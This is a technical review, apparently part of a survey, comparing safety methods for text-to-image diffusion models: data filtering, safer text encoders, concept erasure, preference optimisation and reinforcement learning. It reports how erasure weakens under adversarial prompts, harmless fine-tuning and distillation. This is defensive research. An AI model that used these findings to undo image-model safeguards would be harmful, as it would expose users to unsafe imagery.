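Among the four largest datasets, the unsafe rate rises with the unsafe share, but most of the rise comes early. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% gains 0.9 points, and removing the last 1.2% gains 4.0. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a saturating curve, where $p$ is the unsafe share of the data and $q$ the unsafe rate, both in per cent:

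$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve levels off at about 27%. It has four fitted parameters, and the experiment tested only four different shares of unsafe data, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The curve is therefore best read as a description of these runs.

A later run supports the early rise. Removing half of the flagged images, which left them at 0.6% of the training data, lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 points, and removing the other half lowered it by another 2.7. On that evidence, a filter that misses half of the unsafe images gives only a little over a third of the possible benefit, which supports OpenAI's choice to accept many false alarms.

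In *No Safe Dose*, a model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, because nine in ten prompts invited an unsafe picture. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the rate was 20.6%, or 4 percentage points higher. The paper describes the step from 1.2% in the data to 20.6% in the output as a 17-fold amplification, which overstates the effect of the data.

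LlavaGuard both cleaned the training data and evaluated the output, which could make the cleaning look more effective than it was. Three other classifiers therefore evaluated the same images: LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma 2 and the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion. They flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the cleanest model's images, depending on the classifier. With all three, the rate was lowest for the model trained without flagged images, higher for the one whose training data contained 1.2% flagged images and higher still for the one with 5%.

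Chance in training matters more. The team trained five copies each of the 0% and 1.2% models from different random starting points, and had each copy generate the images five times. The clean (0%) models averaged 17.7% and the 1.2% models averaged 21.8%. However, single runs of the clean models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so a difference of two or three points between two individual models may be due to chance. In the published grid of results, the first row for each group also repeats the first column number for number, which looks like a copying error. The gap between the two averages is probably still real, since two further pairs of training runs on different hardware produced gaps of 4.4 and 4.1 points.

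A model three times larger gave nearly the same result, with 16.3% on clean data and 19.7% on the original. These results cover only one family of models, and its models are small by commercial standards.

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. The Fréchet inception distance was 28.1 for the clean model and 27.9 for the one trained on the original data, and scores for prompt adherence and human appeal barely changed. None of these metrics measures who appears in the pictures, so the experiment doesn't rule out the loss that OpenAI saw. Labelling the images took about 370 GPU-hours, three times as much as an average training run in the original experiments. It would probably add proportionally less computing for a commercial model, whose training takes far longer, and a developer can reuse the labels.

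### Proportion or number

A larger dataset will usually contain more unsafe images, even if the proportion is the same. Friedrich and colleagues used two comparisons to separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from the effect of their proportion.

In the first comparison, 1.2% of the training images were unsafe at each dataset size. The model trained on 8 million images saw 96,000 unsafe ones and the model trained on 1 million saw about 12,000, yet their unsafe rates were 20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain. In the second comparison, the same 96,000 unsafe images were put into datasets of 8 million and 1 million. The unsafe rate was 20.6% with the larger dataset and 26.2% with the smaller one. So the proportion appears to matter, and a filter that removes the same fraction of unsafe images should help about equally at either size. This may not hold for very small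 datasets. With 100,000 images and the same 1.2% share, the rate was 23.5%, perhaps because the model had seen too little variety.

The team acknowledges that the size of the dataset also changed how often the model trained on each image. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. That is about three passes through 8 million images, or about 26 passes through 1 million. The 96,000 unsafe images made up a larger share of the smaller dataset, but the model also trained on each of them eight times as often.

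One extra run helps separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of repetition. The team trained the 0.6% model for twice as long, so that it saw about as many unsafe images in total as the 1.2% model had. Its rate stayed near 18.4% throughout the second half of training and ended at 18.8%, against 20.0% for the 1.2% model. This suggests that repeated exposure alone does little harm. But this was a single run, and each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the safest conclusion is that the proportion matters when the amount of training is fixed.

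### Which requests and which harms

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model had an unsafe rate of around 1%, which the team regards as the classifier's background error. The classifier flagged 12 images from the clean model and 5 from the most contaminated one. On the adversarial prompts, the unsafe rate was 18.3% for the clean model, 22.8% for the model trained on the original data and 29.2% for the most contaminated one.

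A diffusion model learns from images paired with captions. If almost none of the images whose captions mention bowls of fruit were unsafe, deleting unsafe images elsewhere in the training data hardly changes what the model learns about fruit.

The finding has two limitations. First, with 1,000 prompts, the test could easily miss an increase from 1% to 1.5%, which would mean 5,000 more unsafe images a day on a service producing a million. Second, harmless requests vary in how likely they are to produce unsafe images. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, most noticeably in images of women. The request for bathers in the style of an old oil painting is similar. A test set of clearly harmless prompts would not show whether filtering helps with such requests.

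*No Safe Dose* reports that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. That figure compares the clean model with one trained on data whose unsafe share the team had raised to 5%. Compared with training on the original data, filtering lowers the risk from 22.8% to 18.3%. This reduction of about 20% is closer to what a developer with a similar dataset could expect.

The benefit also depends on the type of harm. The output columns below give the share of all 10,000 generated images that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

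| Category | Share of the flagged training images | Output, 0% unsafe data | Output, 1.2% | Output, 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share most consistently across the seven models. Cleaning the original dataset lowered the total by 4.0 points, 1.8 of them from nudity. Hate and self-harm showed no steady trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body or a wound looks like, while hate depends on the meaning of a scene, which may come more from the text encoder. They recommend filtering hardest for visually specific harms and using other measures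 for the rest.

Parts of the table fit this explanation poorly. Weapons are as visually specific as nudity and made up the largest group of flagged images, but their output rate rose by only 0.8 points. Self-harm had only about 190 images to begin with (0.2% of 96,000), and removing so few from 8 million could not have had much effect, whatever the nature of the harm. The more contaminated datasets contain extra copies from each category in equal numbers, so there the model trained on the same few self-harm images repeatedly.

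The team also tested twelve public image models released over more than four years and found that newer ones tended to produce unsafe images more often. The rate of nudity stayed roughly flat, while the rate of self-harm images rose. One would expect this if developers filter sexual material and leave other categories largely alone, although better image quality could also raise the measured rates.

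### What remains when the data is clean

The clean model's 16.6% unsafe rate is the experiment's most important result, because data filtering has nothing left to remove. To test whether unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed could explain this rate, the team rebuilt the clean dataset using only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images, mostly because of LlamaGuard-3, and the retrained model's unsafe rate was 13.6%.

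That dataset was smaller as well as cleaner, so the team also trained two models on 769,000 images each. The model with four-classifier filtering reached 13.8%, and the one with LlavaGuard filtering reached 15.3%. Both differences are within the range that random starting points produced, so stricter filtering may have helped a little or not at all, but it clearly left most of the problem in place.

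Another possible cause is the use of AI-generated training images. The team drew 1.5 million real web images from *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset, filtered them with LlavaGuard and trained the model again. The unsafe rate rose to 23.1%, higher than in any single run of the models trained on cleaned generated images, and higher than the 20.6% of the model trained on the original, unfiltered collection. The source of the images therefore made more difference here than removing the unsafe ones. However, the captions and the size of the dataset also differed. The team also did not train a model on only the real images that all four classifiers accepted, so leftover unsafe images may account for part of the 23.1%.

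MONET also shows how hard it is to call a dataset clean. Its compilers had already removed images flagged by any of three detectors or rejected in an earlier safety review, 2.1% of images in total. They then inspected the closest matches to a small set of known unsafe images and found nothing more. In the sample that Friedrich and colleagues took, 6.1% of images were still flagged by at least one of four classifiers. Part of the gap arises because MONET's detectors are meant to detect "not safe for work" material, while the four classifiers also cover harms such as violence and weapons.

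The remaining explanation is that the model combines things it learned from safe images into unsafe ones. For example, a model trained on images of kitchen knives, people and red paint may be able to draw a stabbing even if none of those images showed one. This explanation is consistent with Thorn's warning about abuse imagery, but the team reached it by ruling out others and did not test it directly.

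A developer could try to prevent a model from generating child sexual abuse material by removing all images of children from its training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this approach, using a harmless concept as a stand-in for abuse material. It found that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models, and that filtering makes legitimate pictures of children harder to generate.

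A smaller test by Friedrich and colleagues was more encouraging about the later stages. They gave the clean model 256 prompts and generated 16 images from each. For 57% of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 40% some were, and for 2% all were. Most prompts that produced unsafe images also produced safe ones, so a reliable output filter could discard an unsafe image and have the model try again. It would have found a safe image within 16 attempts for all but about 2% of these prompts.

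### Filtering and a safer text encoder

The text encoder may also be a source of the remaining unsafe images, because it learned from its own web data, which the team did not filter. Friedrich and colleagues therefore retrained the model with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. The unsafe rate fell from 20.6% to 13.0% with the original data and from 16.6% to 9.6% with the filtered data.

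This makes a two-by-two test of whether the measures help each other, and there are two simple predictions for the combined result. If each measure removes a fixed number of points, filtering takes off 4.0 and SafeCLIP 7.6, leaving $20.6-4.0-7.6=9.0\%$. If each removes a fixed fraction of whatever remains, as two independent filters would, the result is

$$20.6\times\frac{16.6}{20.6}\times\frac{13.0}{20.6}\approx 10.5\%$$

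The measured 9.6% lies between them. The same calculation is possible for the other three classifiers (all values are percentages):

| Classifier judging the output | Neither measure | Filtering only | SafeCLIP only | Both | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 20.6 | 16.6 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
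| ShieldGemma 2 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The experiment doesn't show which prediction is right. For LlavaGuard, sampling error alone makes the gap between the measured result and the additive prediction uncertain by roughly 0.7 points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. But the experiment does make it unlikely that SafeCLIP already prevented every image that filtering would have prevented, because adding the filter would then have left the rate at 13.0%.

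Some of SafeCLIP's apparent benefit comes from the change of architecture. Ordinary CLIP, which has no safety training, had unsafe rates of 18.5% on the original data and 14.7% on the filtered data, both about two points below T5-Gemma. The safety training accounts for the remaining five points or so. Switching to CLIP also lowered the human appeal score from about −1.2 to −1.5, and SafeCLIP scored almost the same as ordinary CLIP. A developer who already uses CLIP would therefore lose very little quality by adopting SafeCLIP, but one who uses a stronger text encoder would lose some. Developers also have to choose the encoder before pre-training, because the model learns to work with it then and can't easily change to another.

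It is less clear why SafeCLIP works. The team tried to find an "unsafe direction" in T5-Gemma's output by subtracting the average encoding of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones. Removing that direction during generation changed the unsafe rate from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference within the margin of error. If the encoder carries unsafe associations, they aren't concentrated in a single direction that a developer could delete.

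### After fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, so Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the benefit of clean data lasts through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a public collection of about 3,000 attractive pictures. Although all four classifiers labelled every picture safe, the unsafe rate rose for every model.

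| Unsafe share in pre-training | Before fine-tuning | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | +8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | +6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | +4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | +5.8 |

The cleanest of these four models lost the most, but the order stayed the same, and the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank only from 9.8 points to 6.9. For a developer starting from the original data, the relevant comparison is between the first two rows, where the advantage of filtering fell from 4.0 points to 1.3. Two-thirds of that advantage disappeared even though the new data contained no unsafe pictures. This matches what Alam and colleagues found for other safety methods.

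The fine-tuning was unusually heavy, with about 1,600 passes over the same few thousand pictures. When the team repeated it on the SafeCLIP model, the images broke up into artefacts that the classifier misclassified as unsafe. A much shorter run avoided this and gave the same 8.7-point increase for the clean model with T5-Gemma. The SafeCLIP model's rate of unsafe images rose by about as much, from 9.2% to 18.6%, but remained about six points below the T5-Gemma model's. The safer encoder therefore kept more of its benefit after fine-tuning than the filter did.

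The team suggests that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and its images more realistic, so the unsafe ones become easier to recognise. This is plausible, but the pre-training results complicate it. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were still crude, the clean model's unsafe rate was 33.5%, and it halved as the model improved. At that early point, a model trained on the original data had almost the same rate. The classifier may have been reacting to malformed figures rather than to anything the model had learned from unsafe images. Human ratings of the same pictures, before and after fine-tuning, would help show whether the model became less safe or the classifier just responded differently.

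These results come from fine-tuning on example pictures. The team did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own images and a developer could penalise unsafe images directly.

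## What does post-training add, and does it last?

Post-training can remove more unsafe output than data filtering, which cut it by about a fifth in *No Safe Dose*. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) found that a common concept-erasure method reduced nudity by two-thirds in one recent model and by more than three-quarters in another, though they used different prompts and a narrower definition of harm than *No Safe Dose*. These gains often shrink when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures or trains it to generate faster.

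### Erasing a concept

Many erasure methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), published in 2023. It needs the name of the unwanted concept but no training images. As *CRCE* (2025) describes it, the developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Both receive the same noisy latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept as its prompt and once with an empty prompt. The other copy sees the concept and learns to match a target computed from those two predictions. Call the prediction with the concept $u_c$ and the one with the empty prompt $u_0$. The loss given in *FlowErase-RL* (2026) is then

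$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-g\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad g=u_0-\eta\,(u_c-u_0)$$

where $g$ is the target, $c$ the concept, $\theta$ the weights in training and $\eta$ a strength that the developer chooses.

With $\eta=0$, the target is the noise the original model would predict without the concept, so the trained model treats the word "nudity" like a blank prompt. A larger $\eta$ moves the target further from the prediction with the concept. If the original model predicts 0.5 at some point in the image with the concept and 0.3 without it, the target is 0.3 for $\eta=0$ and 0.1 for $\eta=1$.

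Bayes' rule shows how this relates to the target distribution derived earlier. At each noise level, the loss aims for images in proportion to

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

which is an image's probability under an empty prompt, divided by a power of the probability that it shows the concept. This is the earlier formula with the reward $-\log p(c\mid x)$ and $\beta=1/\eta$, but it starts from the empty prompt and applies only when the prompt names the concept. The loss doesn't cover a nude that the model might draw for "bathers on a beach, in the style of an old oil painting". Erasure helps there only if the change in the weights carries over to that prompt.

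The developer also chooses which weights to train. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u trains the other layers and has a more general effect. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other images.

Later methods therefore often name a replacement and add a term that protects other concepts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give the general form, here with the noisy latent and step number left out:

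$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_a)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(c_p)\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the edited model $\theta'$ respond to the erased concept $c_e$ as the original model $\theta$ responds to the replacement $c_a$. The second term keeps the edited model's response to a protected concept $c_p$ unchanged. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies the same idea to the matrices through which text enters the denoising network. It can solve for the new weights directly, without generating images or training step by step.

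*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Erasure only suppresses what the model expresses, so later training may bring the concept back.

### Removal against preservation

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, tested how well such methods remove nudity, violence and horror from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study's count of 13 methods includes one method at three strengths and another in two variants. Of the ten distinct methods, eight change the weights and two use guidance.

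The team took 5,637 prompts from four collections, mostly from I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model generated 8,015 images from these prompts. Three people labelled each image, and 42.3% were judged unsafe by majority vote. The main measure, the erasure proportion, is the relative fall in the number of images that an automatic classifier marks unsafe. The team chose the classifier after comparing several with the human labels. A separate test used adversarial prompts.

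| Method | What it changes | Unsafe images removed, four collections | Removed, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | Guidance | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Negative prompt | Guidance | 71.7% | 34.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 70.6% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | Denoising network | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 33.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | Denoising network | 26.1% | 45.6% |
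| SPM | Denoising network | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| ESD-u | Denoising network | 5.4% | 24.4% |

To see whether each method made other pictures worse, Chen and colleagues generated pictures for 10,000 ordinary captions and measured their quality and their match to the caption. ESD-u, which removed the least, had the best Fréchet inception distance, at 17.8. Raising the setting of Safe Latent Diffusion from medium to maximum increased the share removed from 58% to 92% but worsened the distance from 24.0 to 33.4. But MACE removed less than half as much as AdvUnlearn on the four collections and still had the worst image quality of all, with a distance of 51.2.

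Erasure can also remove things the policy allows. SalUn suppressed exposed feet, bellies and other permitted parts of the body more strongly than breasts, genitals and buttocks. Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate the whole human body with nudity. A service that allows swimwear would struggle to correct this, because the over-blocking is in the weights, with no filter threshold to loosen.

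ESD probably scored low because of how the test was set up. Chen and colleagues gave every method that learns from text alone the same 14 target words, from "nudity" to "distorted face", and they note that ESD-u depends heavily on settings tuned to one concept. The method did much better on nudity alone. In a comparison on I2P in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), ESD-u reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 646 to 121. A developer with a broad policy could therefore get a very different ranking of methods from one who wants to remove only nudity.

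The methods that change weights did worst on horror, which depends on mood and symbols more than on particular objects. A longer list of keywords made little difference. Pham and colleagues argue that a keyword captures only a narrow part of a visual concept, and they train on situations instead. To erase a celebrity, their method maps the person's name plus "waving" to "a man waving", and repeats this with many other situations. Because the situation appears in both phrases, the model is less likely to forget waving.

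For methods that edit cross-attention, Pham and colleagues blend contexts into only the words that name the concept, because suppressing the whole phrase would erase the context too. They report about 50% better erasure of celebrities, as scored by a GPT model, along with better preservation of other concepts and more resistance to attempts to recover the erased one. Their experiments covered celebrities, objects, copyrighted characters, nudity and artistic styles, but not horror, where Chen and colleagues found the weakness most pronounced, so it isn't clear that the method fixes it there.

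### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference optimisation trains on judgements about images, so the developer doesn't have to reduce the policy to a list of words. The older approach trains a reward model on people's choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks: every update needs new samples, training involves several large models, and the generator can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

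Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the target distribution $p^*$:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

$Z(c)$ is the same for two images from the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO assumes that people prefer $x^+$ to $x^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. It then trains the model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

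A diffusion model can reach the same picture along many denoising paths, so its exact probability is impractical to compute. Diffusion-DPO minimises an upper bound on the loss instead, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, and approximates the remaining probabilities with ordinary denoising errors. In the version that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, use, the loss is

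$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+,c)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+,c))-(\ell_\theta(x^-,c)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-,c))\big]\Big)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the trained model's error in predicting the noise added to an image, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's error.

At the start the two models are identical and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta=100$ and training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.01 and raises it on the other by 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.13. It would fall by the same amount if the error rose by 0.01 on the preferred image and by 0.03 on the other, even though the model would be worse at both. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so a developer has to check image quality separately.

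AlignGuard applies this to safety with automatically generated pairs. A language model lists harmful concepts, writes an unsafe prompt for each, and rewrites each prompt to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator draws both versions. For the unsafe prompt, the training data marks the safe picture as preferred, so the generator learns to ignore the harmful part. A second loss term rewards the same safe picture for the safe prompt, which helps the generator keep following ordinary instructions.

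The dataset has 23,690 prompts and covers 723 concepts, about seven times as many as earlier methods could erase. When Liu and colleagues trained on all the concepts together, performance fell. The model had trouble learning many distinctions at once, such as allowing a kitchen with knives but not a person being threatened with one. They therefore trained a separate "expert" for each category of harm, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To merge the experts, they ran all of them on a sample of unsafe prompts and, for each unit in the adapter, kept the version from the expert that most often had the strongest response. The merged model adds no time to image generation.

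No person checks which picture in a pair is better. By the paper's measure, the dataset's prompts had a 43% chance of producing an inappropriate image, so many of the "unsafe" pictures may not have broken any rule. AlignGuard's breadth may also have made it less effective at removing nudity. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, images from a model trained this way still showed 425 exposed body parts, against 121 for ESD-u. The comparison is only approximate, because the AlignGuard model was based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whereas their baseline of 646 comes from version 1.4.

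### Learning from scores on its own pictures

AlignGuard's pairs show what the model drew before training began. Online reinforcement learning, which Kumar and colleagues use in SafeDiffusion-R1, scores new pictures throughout training, so the feedback reflects the model's current behaviour. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward comes from HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, which turns an image and a prompt into unit vectors $z_I$ and $z_T$. The ordinary reward is their dot product, which is high when the picture matches the prompt, so it would reward unsafe pictures for unsafe prompts.

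To correct this, Kumar and colleagues average the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtract the average for unsafe ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "safe direction" $v$. If a prompt points away from it, meaning $z_T\cdot v<0$, they shift the prompt's vector before scoring the image:

$$r=z_I\cdot\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The denominator is the same for every image from a given prompt, so images are ranked by $z_I\cdot z_T+0.5\,z_I\cdot v$, a weighted sum of how well the image matches the prompt and how safe it looks. A close enough match can outweigh the safety term, which is the problem with summed rewards that Lamba and colleagues described.

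Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of images and gives image $k$ the score

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s+\delta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rewards of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, for example, become roughly 1.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. The update makes the denoising steps behind the above-average images more likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

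Because the reward is graded, the model can learn even from a group in which every image is unsafe, as long as some are less unsafe than others. A yes-or-no classifier would give all these images the same reward, so every $A_k$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompts on which it most needs correcting.

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 ordinary ones that tested counting, colours and positions. They then used I2P to measure how many exposed body parts the nudity detector NudeNet found and the average share of inappropriate images over seven categories such as hate, violence and self-harm.

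| Model | Exposed body parts | Of these, breasts, genitals or buttocks | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 32.8% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 4 | 18.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 3 | 33.4% |

The abstract cites 18.07% inappropriate images and 15 detections, but no single model achieved both. The version trained without safe descriptions had fewer detections, mostly because its images showed fewer feet, bellies and armpits, and it did much worse on the other harms. The main version's result is more useful because, although its unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity, violent images fell from 46.3% to 17.3% and self-harm images from 47.9% to 15.9%.

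The trained model's accuracy on GenEval, a test of prompts with several objects, colours and positions, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. A model trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.1%, so much of the gain probably came from the ordinary training prompts, which resembled the test. The Fréchet inception distance worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, while UCE left it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues attribute the change to training on generated pictures and consider the measure a poor guide to visible quality.

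They also tried a reward that only penalised images for matching an unsafe prompt. It nearly eliminated nudity, but the distance on that test rose from 90.9 to 167.5, compared with 98.5 with the steered reward. A safety reward therefore has to specify what the model should generate as well as what it should avoid.

### After harmless fine-tuning

In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures removed two-thirds of the benefit of data filtering. Alam and colleagues used their SPQR benchmark to test whether concept erasure is equally fragile when a user or company adapts a protected model for its own purposes, without meaning to undo the protection.

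They applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned each resulting model in three ways. They used LoRA for 1 to 3 passes through the data, trained only the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 passes, and trained all weights for 10 to 20. The datasets had between 1,000 and 50,000 harmless images. Further runs used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, as well as artistic and medical pictures. Two classifiers counted the harmful images generated before and after fine-tuning. On a sample of 250 images, their combined labels agreed well with those of three human raters, with an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1.

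The table gives the safety score before fine-tuning and the robustness scores after it. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Safety before | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA | All weights, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| UCE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| SalUn | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| ESD | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
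| MACE | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| STEREO | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

These scores are best read as a ranking. The paper defines robustness as $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness, so a method scores 0.5 when nothing changes and higher only if harmfulness falls. SalUn scores 1.00 after LoRA even though it produced almost no harmful output before, so the published numbers must use a different scale. Robustness also measures change from the starting point, which makes it easier for a weak method to do well. UCE scores well on robustness, but it removed only about a quarter of unsafe images in Chen and colleagues' test.

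Among the methods that change weights, AdvUnlearn removed the most in Chen and colleagues' comparison and resisted adversarial prompts best. But of all eleven methods, it had the lowest robustness score after LoRA, with captions in other languages and with artistic and medical pictures, and the second lowest in the other two columns of the table. AdvUnlearn trains a model to resist adversarial prompts when its weights are fixed, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A developer who tests only with adversarial prompts would miss this weakness.

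Ordinary quality checks would miss the problem too, because after fine-tuning on general images, every method's Fréchet inception distance improved and no model became worse at following prompts. Alam and colleagues found the same problem with ESD on two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. All eleven methods in their main comparison are forms of erasure, so the results don't show how long the effects of training with preferences or rewards would last.

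### After distillation to a few steps

Many fast image generators are "students" trained to reproduce in one to four denoising steps what a slower "teacher" does in several dozen. Ziv and Sharif compared two teacher-student pairs on 1,000 sexually explicit prompts. One pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its published student, Turbo. The other was FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM, a student they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected explicit nudity.

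| Erasure method | SD 3.5 Large (28 steps) | SD 3.5 Turbo (4 steps) | FLUX Dev (50 steps) | FLUX SCFM (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |

Distillation raised the unsafe rate in both pairs before any erasure. The students also stayed less safe than their teachers after erasure, partly because they started from higher rates. How much distillation weakened erasure depended on the method and the model. ESD removed 78% of the nudity from FLUX Dev and 74% from its student. UCE removed a larger share from Turbo than from its teacher, 30% against 24%. EraseAnything's reduction on Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 39% to 7% with distillation.

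Running the original models with fewer steps had a smaller effect. At 16 steps, nudity rose from 25.6% to 28.1% for FLUX Dev and from 8.2% to 10.0% for FLUX Dev treated with EraseAnything. Kumar and colleagues found that SafeDiffusion-R1 stayed safe under nine sampling methods, but they used 50 steps each time.

Ziv and Sharif found no direct conflict between training for speed and training for erasure, as the weight changes each requires were almost at right angles. The problem seems to be the signal that ESD uses, which is the difference between predictions with and without the concept. Teachers usually strengthen the prompt's effect through guidance during sampling, while many students have learned to reproduce that guidance in their weights. This makes the difference larger and changes its direction. For Turbo, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the teacher's, where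 1 would mean the same direction. Turbo was also about twice as sensitive to small changes in its weights. Ziv and Sharif present these as likely contributors and don't claim a full causal explanation.

Their own method, DICE, keeps ESD's loss but trains evenly across all noise levels, because the signal is most distorted where noise is heaviest. It also penalises any departure from the student's original predictions and reduces attention from the image to the unwanted word. The share of images in which NudeNet detected nudity fell to 3.2% for Turbo and 5.3% for FLUX SCFM, with little loss of quality at four steps. However, the Stable Diffusion safety checker still flagged 43% and 42% of their images, respectively. DICE also remained vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which produced nudity in 12% to 50% of images, depending on the model and the prompt set.

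### The order of training steps

A developer who wants a fast model with a concept erased can erase the concept before distillation, erase it afterwards, or train a LoRA adapter on the teacher and attach it to the student. Ziv and Sharif tried all three with EraseAnything, though they had the resources to test the first only on FLUX. None of the three produced a student as safe as the erased teacher. The transferred adapter came closest, but it requires access to the teacher and a student with the same architecture. Erasing first means repeating a compute-heavy distillation for every new concept, so they recommend erasing afterwards with a method designed for students.

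Together with SPQR, this suggests fine-tuning for quality and style first, then distilling the model if it has to be fast, and erasing concepts last, using settings tested on the model produced by the earlier steps. This order is inferred from tests of two steps at a time, because none of these studies compared different orders of the whole sequence. It is unclear where preference optimisation or online reinforcement learning should go. Both can improve quality and safety in the same run, which would avoid a separate quality step that undoes the safety training, but a later distillation could still weaken the result.

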